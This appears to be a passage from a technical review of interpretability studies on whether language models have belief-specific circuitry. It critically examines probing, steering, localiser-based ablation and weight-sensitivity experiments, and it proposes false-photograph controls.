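Separation can also arise in vision networks without being built in. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects split into largely separate systems for the two. Networks trained on only one of these tasks did poorly on the other, which suggests that the tasks need different features. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees.

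More recent work suggests that separation depends on the environment. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two modules and gave each a picture of a handwritten digit. The modules needed to exchange only one bit of information to solve the task, but they specialised strongly only when they had very few connections between them. Specialisation was also more likely when neurons or connections were scarce, and it disappeared when the two digits were usually the same.

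These are toy networks, but the last result has a plausible parallel in text. Characters are usually right about where things are, so a model can often predict their behaviour from the facts, which weakens the pressure to develop separate machinery for beliefs. Based on Béna and Goodman's results, the ample capacity of large models should weaken that pressure further.

Large language models nevertheless separate some kinds of task. Han and colleagues estimated which neurons mattered most for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of top neurons common to both by the number in either. This ratio averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains, which means that two tasks shared roughly 23% of their top neurons if they came from the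 same domain and about 6% if they didn't.

Disrupting one task's top neurons reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%. Social reasoning had the weakest effect within its domain:

| Source of the disrupted neurons | Drop within the domain | Drop across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
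| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The low figure for social reasoning could mean that the models spread this work over more neurons, or that the social tasks had less in common with one another.

Similar vocabulary within a domain might explain some of the overlap, but Han and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain all of it. They note that GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. GPT-2 also represents word meanings less well, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but direct controls for similarity of meaning also suggested that vocabulary doesn't explain all of the overlap.

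This is strong evidence that specialisation can arise without limits on wiring or energy, but much weaker evidence that it arises for beliefs in particular. In one of the social tasks, the model infers that someone feels angry when a colleague takes credit for their work. A model could handle such judgements separately from arithmetic and still use one process to work out what Jenny believes and what her photograph shows.

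It is less clear when the separation forms. Li and Li saw the overlap between their two grammar tasks rise in two sudden jumps within about the first 80 steps of training. Their theory-of-mind tasks showed no such change, but the model had not yet begun to learn them, so this experiment does not test the predictions about the order of learning.

Brains can also share components across tasks while controlling them differently for each task. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks. They found that the same subspaces of neural activity carried the relevant information in more than one task, but each task engaged them differently. So even if language models closely resembled brains, that would not necessarily be evidence for specialised circuitry.

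### A prior expectation

In most of these experiments, tasks shared machinery where they needed the same computation. Belief and photograph stories share much of their computation, since both require the model to store an old location, keep it separate from the new one and retrieve it when asked. A model is therefore unlikely to learn all of these steps separately for each kind of story.

Tracking a belief does require more than tracking a photograph. Jenny's belief can change if she sees the move through the window or hears about it from Alan, while the photograph will stay the same. Steele and colleagues also note that sentences about belief don't always allow one name for a thing to replace another. If the fridge is Alan's birthday present, a photograph of the fridge is a photograph of Alan's birthday present. But Jenny can believe that the chocolate is in the fridge without believing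 that it is in Alan's birthday present, because she may not know they are the same thing. These extra requirements could lead a model to develop a separate step for working out or selecting a person's view.

A reasonable estimate, before any evidence about beliefs inside models, would be 50% for shared parts with a belief-specific selection step, 40% for full reuse and 10% for specialisation throughout. The first two are close because simple stories may never require the selection step. If Jenny just leaves the room and comes back, her belief stays as it was when she left, just as a photograph taken at that moment would, and a model could treat the two alike.

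## Probes for belief in model activations

Early studies of how language models represent beliefs mostly used probes, which take little compute to train and don't require a theory of how the model works.

### How a belief probe works

In one story from BigToM, a set of stories that GPT-4 wrote from templates, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The story has two versions, which differ in whether Noor sees the swap. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) followed each version with a statement about the milk and labeled whether the statement is true and whether it matches what Noor believes.

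| Story | Statement | True? | Matches Noor's belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

To train a probe for Noor's belief, researchers run the model on the story and statement and record its activations at the last token. For one attention head in Mistral-7B, this gives a vector *x* of 128 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability that the statement matches Noor's belief:

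*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

For example, a total of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model's, so that the probe gives higher probabilities to the correct labels. The researchers then score the probe on stories not used in training, counting any probability above 50% as a "yes". Half of the statements match the character's belief, so guessing scores 50%.

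One strength of the design is that neither the truth of a statement nor whether Noor saw the swap predicts on its own whether she believes the statement. Her belief depends on the combination, which a linear probe can't compute from the two facts separately. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the model has probably combined them already.

### What control labels can rule out

A probe on a large model can have thousands of weights, enough to fit accidental patterns in its training stories. Researchers can test for this with control labels. In the version that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, each word gets a random label, which stays the same in training and testing. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising the words. If it does almost as well on them as on the real labels, we learn little about the model from its score on the real labels.

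Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) shuffled the belief labels across stories in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. Their probes scored at chance on the shuffled labels, and the researchers took this as evidence that the scores on the real labels did not come from spurious patterns. But no probe can beat chance at predicting shuffled labels on new stories, so a probe that had only memorised its training set would also have scored at chance.

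In their other, more informative control, they compressed the activations to between 2 and 1,000 numbers, so the probe had far fewer weights to fit. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy when the activations were compressed to a small fraction of their original size.

These controls test whether a probe has found a real pattern, but not which one. If Noor's belief always coincides with some simpler property of the stories, both properties have the same labels, and shuffling the labels breaks their link to both.

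### Decoding and steering Mistral-7B

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on every attention head of two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. In Mistral, probes on many heads could detect whether a statement was true, and the best reached 97.8% accuracy. Probes for a character's belief were at chance on most heads but did better on a group in the middle layers, where the best reached 78.3%. Choosing the best of about a thousand heads inflates the top score a little, though accuracy was still reliably above 75% after a correction for multiple tests. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later used the same method to find belief-sensitive heads in models that process video.

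Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to sort each example into one of the table's four rows. The best head reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe can do this even if the model doesn't represent Noor's belief, because two separate facts identify the row, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. The second fact may be easy to read, since the two versions of the story differ only in whether Noor "sees" or "does not see" her coworker.

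They then tested whether the directions affect Mistral's answers by adding a fixed vector to the output of 16 attention heads while the model answered questions about what characters believed.

| Direction added | True-belief questions | False-belief questions | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
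| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is untrue" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction that decodes the character's belief had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger signals about reality may have overpowered it. We would also expect this result if the model didn't use the information the probe found.

Steering along the last direction, which comes from the four-way probe, clearly changed Mistral's answers. But the added vector is the same in every story, so it carries no information about whether Noor saw the swap. It may simply push all answers away from the current state of the world and towards the old one. That could still help Mistral get both versions right if it already favored the current state less when the character had missed the event. In DeepSeek, the same kind of steering raised false-belief accuracy from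 47% to 74% but lowered true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%. The share of stories with both versions right rose by only one point, to 38%, so the steering mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

The directions carried over to other tests of belief. On questions about what a character would do next, steering with the direction found on belief questions raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 30% to 40%. On ToMi, a benchmark with quite different stories, false-belief accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. Steering hardly changed Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so it did no obvious general damage. But MMLU doesn't test whether steering also changes the model's answers about an outdated photograph.

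### Layers, model size and wording

Bortoletto and colleagues extended the method to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They probed the residual stream, again using BigToM.

In every model, probes could easily decode whether the statement was true. Their accuracy reached 95% even in the smallest Pythia model and approached 100% within the first few layers of larger models. This doesn't require much understanding, because the true statement in these stories always describes the new state. A probe could succeed by detecting that the statement matches the most recent change.

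The character's belief was harder to decode, and accuracy rose mainly in the middle layers. Accuracy also rose with model size. It reached around 80% in Llama-2-13B but about 60% in Pythia-12B, which had trained on roughly a seventh as much text. Fine-tuning the Llama-2 models for chat raised the best layer's accuracy by 20 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion.

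In the earliest layers, the belief probes scored below chance (50%). Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and report that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and set every below-chance score to 50%. Overfitting alone should lower accuracy only to chance. A probe can score below chance if a test story closely resembles a training story with the opposite label, as the two versions of Noor's story do. If that is the cause, later studies should put both versions in the training set or both in the test set.

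Bortoletto and colleagues also varied the prompt. Decoding of the character's belief generally became less accurate when they:

- added ten random tokens before the statement
- added a second statement, taken from an unrelated story
- specified that the statement referred to the end of the story

The last result is surprising because the clarification should have removed an ambiguity. Accuracy rose when the story spelled out the character's initial belief, perhaps because the probe could then use a direct match between the story and the statement. Accuracy at decoding the truth barely changed, falling to about 95% at worst. So the model's representation of the belief is either weaker or less consistently available at the last token, the only one these probes read. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* adds that the probes do not distinguish where a model stores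 a value from where it selects whose view to report.

Bortoletto and colleagues had more success with steering than Zhu and colleagues did. They averaged the activations for correct and incorrect completions of the same stories, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations as it answered. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose from 47% to 91%. Accuracy improved on both true and false beliefs.

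But a vector built from right and wrong answers may represent correctness more than anyone's belief. Steering with it also improved every model's score on control stories in which the event changes nothing, such as one where a musician starts playing while Noor makes the drink. Bortoletto and colleagues took this as a sign that the steering does no harm elsewhere, but a general push towards correct answers would also raise these scores.

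### Artificial units and human neurons

*Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023) compared model units with the human prefrontal neurons from the 2021 recordings. Of those 212 neurons, 49 (23%) had responded differently to true and false beliefs. Jamali and colleagues gave versions of the same stories, 76 in all, to models from the Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2 families. They averaged each unit's value over the words of the question, which were identical in the true-belief and false-belief versions, and tested whether this average differed between the two.

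Units that distinguished true-belief from false-belief trials were most common in the middle and later layers, reaching 6.3% of units in one layer of Falcon-40B. In each model's layer where they were most common, they averaged 3.9% of units for models with at least 12 billion parameters and 0.6% for those with 7 billion or fewer.

These percentages should be compared with the share of units that would pass by chance. At the threshold of p < 0.05, about 5% of irrelevant units would normally pass, but the test ignored that the stories came in near-identical pairs, which probably made chance results rarer. Jamali and colleagues provided a better baseline by scrambling the words of each story. Significantly fewer units in the large models then passed, so the effect is probably real. The percentages are still hard to compare directly with the 23% of human neurons, because the two measurements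 differ in noise and in how the researchers sampled the units.

Jamali and colleagues also trained a classifier on all the units in a layer, keeping each pair of stories together when they split the data. It distinguished true-belief from false-belief stories with 75% accuracy in the larger models, 81% in Falcon-40B and 67% in the smaller models. With scrambled stories, accuracy fell to 55%.

The classifier only had to identify whether a belief was true, not what the belief was. In one false-belief story, Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter and it falls to the floor. In the matching true-belief story, nobody touches the wallet. A classifier could tell these apart by detecting whether the wallet moved. Scrambling the words doesn't rule this out, because it also obscures what happened to the wallet.

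Another story nearly provides the missing control. Ned helps photograph an apple on a tree, then leaves before the wind blows the apple to the ground. Jamali and colleagues asked where Ned believes the apple is and where it is now. They could also have asked where the apple is in the photograph.

### The order in which models learn

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested saved copies of models from different points in training, because tests of finished models can't show whether belief reasoning grew out of a more general skill. They studied behaviour and did not use probes. They took the passages and scoring from Trott and colleagues' survey of open models.

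The models came from the Olmo 2 family, which trained on four to five trillion tokens, and the Pythia family, which trained on about 300 billion. Pythia models stayed around chance at every size, and so did the smallest Olmo 2 model. Only the Olmo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters clearly improved, and this happened late in training.

Rivière and colleagues also tested situation modelling, the ability to report basic facts about a scene, with prompts such as "At the start of the story, John put the shovel in the" and "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to answer these earlier and more accurately than questions about false beliefs.

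Like the results from the stroke patient PF, this order counts against the idea that belief reasoning is only a lookup of an earlier location. The model could report the shovel's earlier location before it could reliably say where an uninformed character would look. One difference between the two questions is that "at the start of the story" specifies which moment to look up, whereas the model has to work out which moment matters for a belief question.

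The result best fits the mixed account from the previous section, in which general storage and retrieval are in place before a step that selects the relevant view. But a specialised belief system would also need information about where the object had been, so it too might develop after situation modelling. The selection step could also be used for photographs. To find out, researchers would have to test the same saved models on what an outdated photograph shows.

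*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) provides related evidence that much of the difficulty in belief reasoning lies in general skills. When models received a reliable record of the world state, the remaining gap in belief reasoning was much smaller than expected from their overall scores.

It is also unclear how much belief reasoning the Olmo 2 model had learned. Late in training, its accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief passages that ended with a character going to fetch the object, while its accuracy fell on true-belief passages that ended with what the character "thinks". Both changes could come from a stronger tendency to name the object's old location.

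Other errors suggest that the model wasn't tracking each character's beliefs separately. In one passage, Marta moves some wine from the garage to the fridge while David is out. Marta knows where the wine is, yet the model favoured the old location for prompts such as "Marta thinks the wine is in the". It also leaned towards the old location when David had missed the move, even though the prompt was about Marta. The model may have represented that someone in the story had outdated information without reliably representing who. Such a signal could help a classifier distinguish false-belief from true-belief stories, and researchers could easily mistake it for a representation of a particular person's belief.

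The model also did poorly when asked who had put an object in its first location, and tended to name the character who moved it later. This is surprising if its answers about beliefs depend on a coherent record of who did what.

### Readable information that a model may not use

A successful belief probe is consistent with both dedicated belief-tracking circuitry and reuse of more general circuitry, and the model may not use the information the probe decodes. In the study by Jamali and colleagues, for example, the classifier reached 67% accuracy on the smaller models, although those models answered false-belief questions at or below chance.

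*Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that, during training, representations become readable before they become causal, so a probe might detect a belief that a half-trained model doesn't yet rely on. Work on the shared value slot also found that belief can be distinguishable from reality even at a site that doesn't select between them.

A probe may also have learned a broader property than belief. The classifier that separates true-belief from false-belief stories could be detecting that something in the story differs from reality. That would not explain the probe that decodes what Noor believes, which also has to work when she is right. But that probe could be detecting whether a statement matches the latest information available to the source in question, which could be a photograph or a map as well as a person.

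### Testing a belief probe on photographs

Researchers can check whether the circuitry is specialised for belief by training a probe on beliefs and testing it, without further training, on photographs. A camera would replace Noor in the story, and its last picture of the pitcher would come after the coworker's swap in one version and before it in the other. The statements about oat and almond milk would stay the same, but the labels would record whether they match the picture. If the circuitry is specialised for belief, the probe should fail on the photographs.

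The probe might also fail just because the wording has changed, so the test needs two comparisons. Scoring the same probe on belief stories in a new format shows how much a change of wording lowers accuracy. Scoring a probe trained directly on photograph stories shows whether the model represents the content of the picture at all.

For example, suppose the belief probe scores 78% on stories like Noor's, 70% on belief stories in a new format and 69% on photograph stories. Accuracy falls 8 points when the format changes and only one more when the story is about a photograph instead of a belief, so there is no evidence that the probe detects anything specific to beliefs. If it instead fell to 50% on photograph stories, while a probe trained on those stories reached 78%, the model would appear to encode beliefs and photographs differently.

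Zhu and colleagues, Bortoletto and colleagues, and Jamali and colleagues did not run this test. Zhu and colleagues came closest with their transfer from BigToM to ToMi, but both benchmarks ask about beliefs. Steele and colleagues make a similar comparison by changing activations instead of only reading them, and they include counterfactual, fictional and past situations.

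## Finding belief units with a localiser and removing them

Ablation can show whether a model relies on a component, but researchers first have to decide which components to remove. Several groups have used a functional localiser to choose them, adapting the method neuroscientists use to find the RTPJ.

### From voxels to units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models ten false-belief stories and, as controls, ten false-photograph stories, all written for brain scans. In one belief story, the Garcia family leaves a game tied at 3–3 and takes the subway home. The game ends 5–3 while they are travelling, and the question is whether they arrive home believing the score is 5–3. One control story describes books from the early 1900s that record a country's economic success. A plague then ruins the economy, and the question is whether novels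 from the early 1900s portray the country as wealthy.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the stories through the model and record every unit after every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged each unit's value over all the tokens of a story.
2. For each unit, calculate how reliably its value is higher for belief stories than for photograph stories.
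3. Keep the 1% of units with the highest scores, which is about 1,310 in Llama-3.1-8B.
4. Set those units to zero while the model answers new belief questions, and compare its accuracy with what happens when the same number of other units are set to zero.

The score in the second step is a *t*-statistic:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m* is the unit's average value, *s* is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of stories, with 1 for belief stories and 2 for photograph stories. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 for beliefs and 0.5 for photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. With ten stories of each kind, *t* is 2.2. But even if none of the 131,072 units truly responded more to belief stories, about 1,310 would be expected to score above 2.55 by chance. This unit would therefore probably miss the top 1%, displaced by units that scored higher by chance.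 With 100 stories of each kind, its *t* would be 7.1, which almost never happens by chance.

Because the method always keeps the top 1% of units, it would return 1,310 "belief units" even from a model with random weights, so the evidence has to come from the last step.

### Strong results for language, weak ones for belief

The method works well for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then removed the units that responded more to the sentences. In all ten models they tested, scores on grammar and language tests fell sharply. Mistral-7B's average fell from 76% to 45%, whereas removing random units only lowered it to 75%. Without its language units, Llama-3.1-8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of".

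For theory of mind, they tested ten models on ToMi, a benchmark of stories in which someone moves an object from one container to another. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on the 231 false-belief questions, and the average across all ten.

| Model | Intact | Belief units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 65% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 64% | 70% |
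| Phi-3.5-mini | 51% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| Average of all ten | 62% | 51% | 54% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two other models, removing belief units did more harm than removing random units, as expected if the localiser finds units dedicated to belief. AlKhamissi and colleagues report a very small p-value for these four, but it means little because they grouped the models by whether they showed the effect. Across all ten models, removing belief units lowered performance by only three points more than removing random units, which is well within chance if each model counts as one observation (*t* = 0.7). The gap would be 6.6 points without Qwen2.5-3B, where removing random units did far more harm than removing belief units. There may be a real effect in some models, but it is far weaker than the effect for language.

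It is also unclear what the four models lost. A model that starts naming the object's current location more often will do worse on false-belief questions and better on true-belief questions. Without its belief units, Phi-3.5-mini got 98% of true-belief questions right and 18% of false-belief questions, so it was naming the current location almost every time. Removing random units had nearly the same effect. Llama-3.1-8B scored 75% on true-belief questions with or without its belief units. The damage may have been specific to false beliefs, or the same shift may have hidden a broader loss.

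ToMi also includes questions about where an object was at the beginning of the story. These could have shown whether a model had lost the old location itself or, as seemed true of the stroke patient PF, only the ability to connect it to a character. AlKhamissi and colleagues used only the belief questions, and they did not test the models on outdated photographs after removing the units.

### Arithmetic units that mattered more for belief

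*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also process images. It again used ten stories of each kind. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters, so small size is unlikely to explain the results.

They tested the 11 language models on three sets of belief questions: ToMi, a set with more complex stories, and a set based on conversations between several characters. Removing the top 1% of belief units did not do significantly more harm on any of the sets than removing random units or the units that responded least.

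They also used a localiser for arithmetic, which picks out units that respond more to hard sums than to easy ones. In the version AlKhamissi and colleagues had built, a hard sum was 151 + 192 and an easy one was 7 + 15. Neuroscientists use such contrasts to find the multiple-demand network, a set of brain regions that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. Removing the arithmetic units hurt performance on all three sets of belief questions more than removing the belief units did.

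One explanation is that belief questions depend on general processing that hard sums also need, which would be a form of reuse. Another is that the arithmetic units matter for almost everything, including reading the instructions. Jamaa and colleagues scored the models' written answers, so a model that could no longer follow the instructions would lose points even if it still represented the character's belief.

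The arithmetic localiser was also a poor guide to which units matter for mathematics. On a set of mathematics questions, removing the units that responded least did significantly more harm than removing those that responded most. These results are stronger evidence against the localiser than against dedicated belief circuitry.

### A hundred stories of each kind

To address the shortage of stories, Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 for each of 14 conditions, based on materials from earlier brain-imaging studies. They then ran the localisers on 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and tested each model on 19 to 24 sets of questions about theory of mind and pragmatics. As a control, they removed the same number of units with scores closest to zero.

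Averaged over models and localisers, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than removing the control units did (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11). The corresponding difference for pragmatics was 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12).

These figures come from a type of regression that normally measures effects in log-odds, so they are not percentage points. The log-odds of an accuracy *a* is the natural logarithm of *a*/(1 − *a*). On that scale, a model that starts at 70% accuracy would fall to about 65.9% without the control units and 64.5% without the selected units. Removing the control units would therefore cause about three-quarters of the drop that removing the selected units causes.

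Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret the results as suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics are functionally integrated. As they had predicted, removing the units harmed both abilities more than the control did, and the extra harm was almost the same for each. Scores on two tests of general language ability did not reliably fall. Across 48 intact models, theory-of-mind scores also correlated with pragmatics scores (r = 0.68) and predicted them better than general language scores did.

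The results did not confirm their prediction that the removal would harm pragmatics more than general language. Language scores fell by an estimated 0.13 (interval −0.10 to 0.35), so the damage to language could have been as large as the damage to pragmatics. The correlation across models is also weak evidence for shared mechanisms, since a more capable model tends to do better at both.

The localisers also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. The table shows how much more removing each localiser's units lowered theory-of-mind scores than removing its control units did. A negative figure means that removing the control units lowered scores more.

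| Stories about minds | Control stories | Extra fall in theory-of-mind scores |
|---|---|---|
| What players in an economic game believe or intend | The outcomes of the same games | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) |
| False beliefs and unfulfilled desires | Outdated photographs, descriptions, physical events | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) |
| Lies and irony | Literal or irrelevant remarks | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) |
| Knowingly harming someone else | Accidentally harming oneself | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) |
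| All of these together | All of these together | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) |

The localiser built from economic games had the largest effect but was also the only one to reliably lower general language scores. Its two conditions differed only in the question asked about each story. In one story, a glitch turns Nora's fair offer to Ben into an offer of one euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. The question is either what Ben believes about the offer or how much money he will have. But Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded each unit at the last token before the answer, where the model computes its next word. The localiser could therefore have picked out units that help produce a clause about someone's motives rather than a sum of money.

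The combined localiser, which used all 1,400 stories, did no better than its control, so having more stories was not enough. Luck in selecting the units does not explain this result. When Tsvilodub and colleagues selected units using nine-tenths of the stories, those units usually showed the same preference on the remaining tenth. This happened in at least nine of the ten splits for both the combined localiser and the one about harm. Both found units that reliably responded differently to stories about minds, but theory-of-mind performance depended no more on these units than on the control units.

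The researchers ranked units by the absolute value of *t*, so a unit that responds strongly to photographs and weakly to beliefs could count as a theory-of-mind unit. The photograph stories were one of four kinds of control for the belief localiser. A stricter version required each kind of mental story to differ from each kind of control. Its effect was about half as large, at 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27), though the researchers found no reliable difference between the two versions.

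### Keeping track of boxes

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, with questions about the contents of several boxes, and on analogies.

Removing the units found with the belief and game localisers harmed entity tracking about as much as theory of mind and pragmatics, or more. For most of the localisers, performance fell most on entity tracking. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent, so the removal is less likely to have simply damaged reasoning in general. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on mechanisms for tracking entities.

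The box task involves no beliefs, so units used only for beliefs probably would not matter there. The result fits both full reuse and the mixed account. If the localiser identified some units from the general parts that store and fetch locations and some from the belief-specific selection step, removing them all would harm performance on both tasks.

The box task is a weaker control than a photograph task because it never requires the model to report outdated information. Entity tracking may also be more fragile than the other tasks. A question about seven boxes has one right answer among many plausible ones, whereas a model can answer some theory-of-mind questions from general knowledge of how people behave. Removing the same units could therefore reduce entity-tracking performance more, even if those units contributed equally to entity tracking and theory of mind.

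### Choosing weights by their effect

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, selected parts of the model by how much they affect its answers instead of how they respond to stories. They worked with weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each weight, they calculated the gradient *g*, which measures how quickly the model's error on the last word of a theory-of-mind story changes as the weight changes. They then squared the gradient and averaged it over the stories:

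sensitivity = (*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *g*ₙ²) / *n*

They selected the most sensitive weights, excluded any that were also important for predicting ordinary web text, and replaced those that remained with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. This changed at most five weights in every 100,000.

They tested the models on Kosinski's stories, which include two kinds of false-belief question and six kinds of control. In one control, the character opens the bag and sees what is inside. Across the 14 models that use the most common method of encoding word order, average accuracy over all eight kinds fell from 57% to 46%. Changing random weights had no such effect.

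The damage extended to the control questions, though. Averaged over the same 14 models, accuracy fell from 41% to 32% on the false-belief questions and from 63% to 50% on the controls, a loss of about a fifth on each. Individual models varied widely. Llama-3-8B fell from 57% to 26% on false beliefs and only from 63% to 57% on the controls, which looks like a deficit specific to false beliefs. But the version trained to follow instructions rose from 78% to 80% on false beliefs and fell from 55% to 42% on the controls.

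The changed models also became worse at copying text, especially longer passages, and most did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Wu and colleagues trace these problems to how the models encode position. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. These 14 models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in the vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the comparison reflects how far apart the two tokens are.

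The sensitive weights mostly affected the pairs of numbers with the strongest activations. Changing these weights weakened the match between queries and the key of the first token, where many heads put excess attention. Some of that attention then went to the wrong words. Wu and colleagues also tested Jamba-1.5-Mini, which does not use rotary encoding, and its average score rose from 62% to 63%. This fits their explanation, but Jamba's architecture also differs from the other models' in many other ways.

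A model that has trouble finding the right place in a story will fail when asked where Jenny thinks the chocolate is, and probably also when asked what her photograph shows. The weights are therefore needed to answer belief questions well, but they do not look like dedicated belief circuitry.

The selection procedure makes this kind of result likely. It leaves out weights needed for ordinary text, but predicting the next word of a web page rarely depends on one detail from several sentences earlier, so weights that help a model retrieve such details can remain in the selection. Leaving out the weights that matter for photograph questions would have isolated belief better. Wu and colleagues also tried 25 proportions of weights for each model and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, which exaggerates the effect.

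### A model arranged like a sheet of cortex

The units in an ordinary transformer have no meaningful position, so a localiser cannot find a "region" in the way a brain scan can. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) took a version of Qwen2.5 that handles text, images and sound, assigned its units positions on a flat sheet, and trained it further so that neighbouring units responded alike. Because this training encourages clusters, the clusters in their model are not evidence that ordinary models group their units in the same way.

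The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") shows how much more strongly the selected units respond to one kind of material than to another. It is the difference between the average responses to the two kinds, divided by how much the responses vary. In the study, d′ was 1.39 for sentences over non-words, 0.54 for arithmetic over stories, and 0.15 for false beliefs over false photographs. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen sentence produces a higher response than a random string of non-words 84% of the time, but a belief story produces a higher response than a photograph story only 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

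The preference for beliefs was nevertheless highly significant (p < 0.001). The test treated the 598 selected units as independent observations, but training had pushed neighbouring units to respond alike, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

The gap between 1.39 and 0.15 also partly reflects the choice of controls. Sentences differ from non-words in nearly every respect relevant to a language model, while belief and photograph stories are similar by design. Comparing belief stories with non-words would have produced a much larger figure, even though the units would be no more specialised.

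Weak selectivity doesn't rule out an important causal role either. The model's face units had a d′ of only 0.36, but when the researchers suppressed the most face-selective tenth of the units that process images, the model could identify almost no faces. It still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. If belief units are similarly specialised, suppressing them should make the model fail belief questions but still answer photograph questions correctly. The suppression experiments tested only vision, so they don't show whether the belief cluster would pass this test.

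### What a contrast leaves out

As in brain scans, the subtraction hides any part the model uses equally for belief and photograph stories. So a localiser is poorly suited to finding reused parts, though it may pick up some by accident.

A localiser can also miss units that represent what someone believes. A unit that represents "cupboard" might be active in any story where the answer is "cupboard", whether the story is about Jenny's belief or her photograph. Across many stories with different answers, its activity would not differ consistently between belief stories and photograph stories. The units with the highest scores may instead respond to names or to words such as "believes", and the model can often still answer correctly without them.

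For these reasons, the negative results from Jamaa and colleagues are only weak evidence against a belief-specific selection step. The step might also lie in a few attention heads, and Jamaa and colleagues point out that they recorded only the output of whole layers, which can hide what happens inside a layer.

Setting units to zero causes a different problem, because zero may be far from a unit's normal value. Suppose a unit averages 20.5 for belief stories and 20 for photograph stories. Setting it to zero changes it by about 40 times the difference that the localiser detected. Later layers receive a value that may never have occurred in training, and they can fail for reasons unrelated to belief. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so setting a unit to zero after layer 12 also erases everything that earlier layers added to that unit.

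In many transformers, a few units have values far larger than the rest. Removing random units may sometimes have done so much harm because the selection included one of these, which could disrupt the whole model. This might be why Qwen2.5-3B's false-belief score fell from 82% to 47%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge alternatives to setting units to zero. Researchers could replace a unit's value with its average over many stories, which removes information specific to a particular story but keeps the value in its normal range. Or they could copy in the value from a matched story, as in activation patching, so that the change reflects only what differs between the two stories.

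## Tracing the steps by which a model answers a belief question

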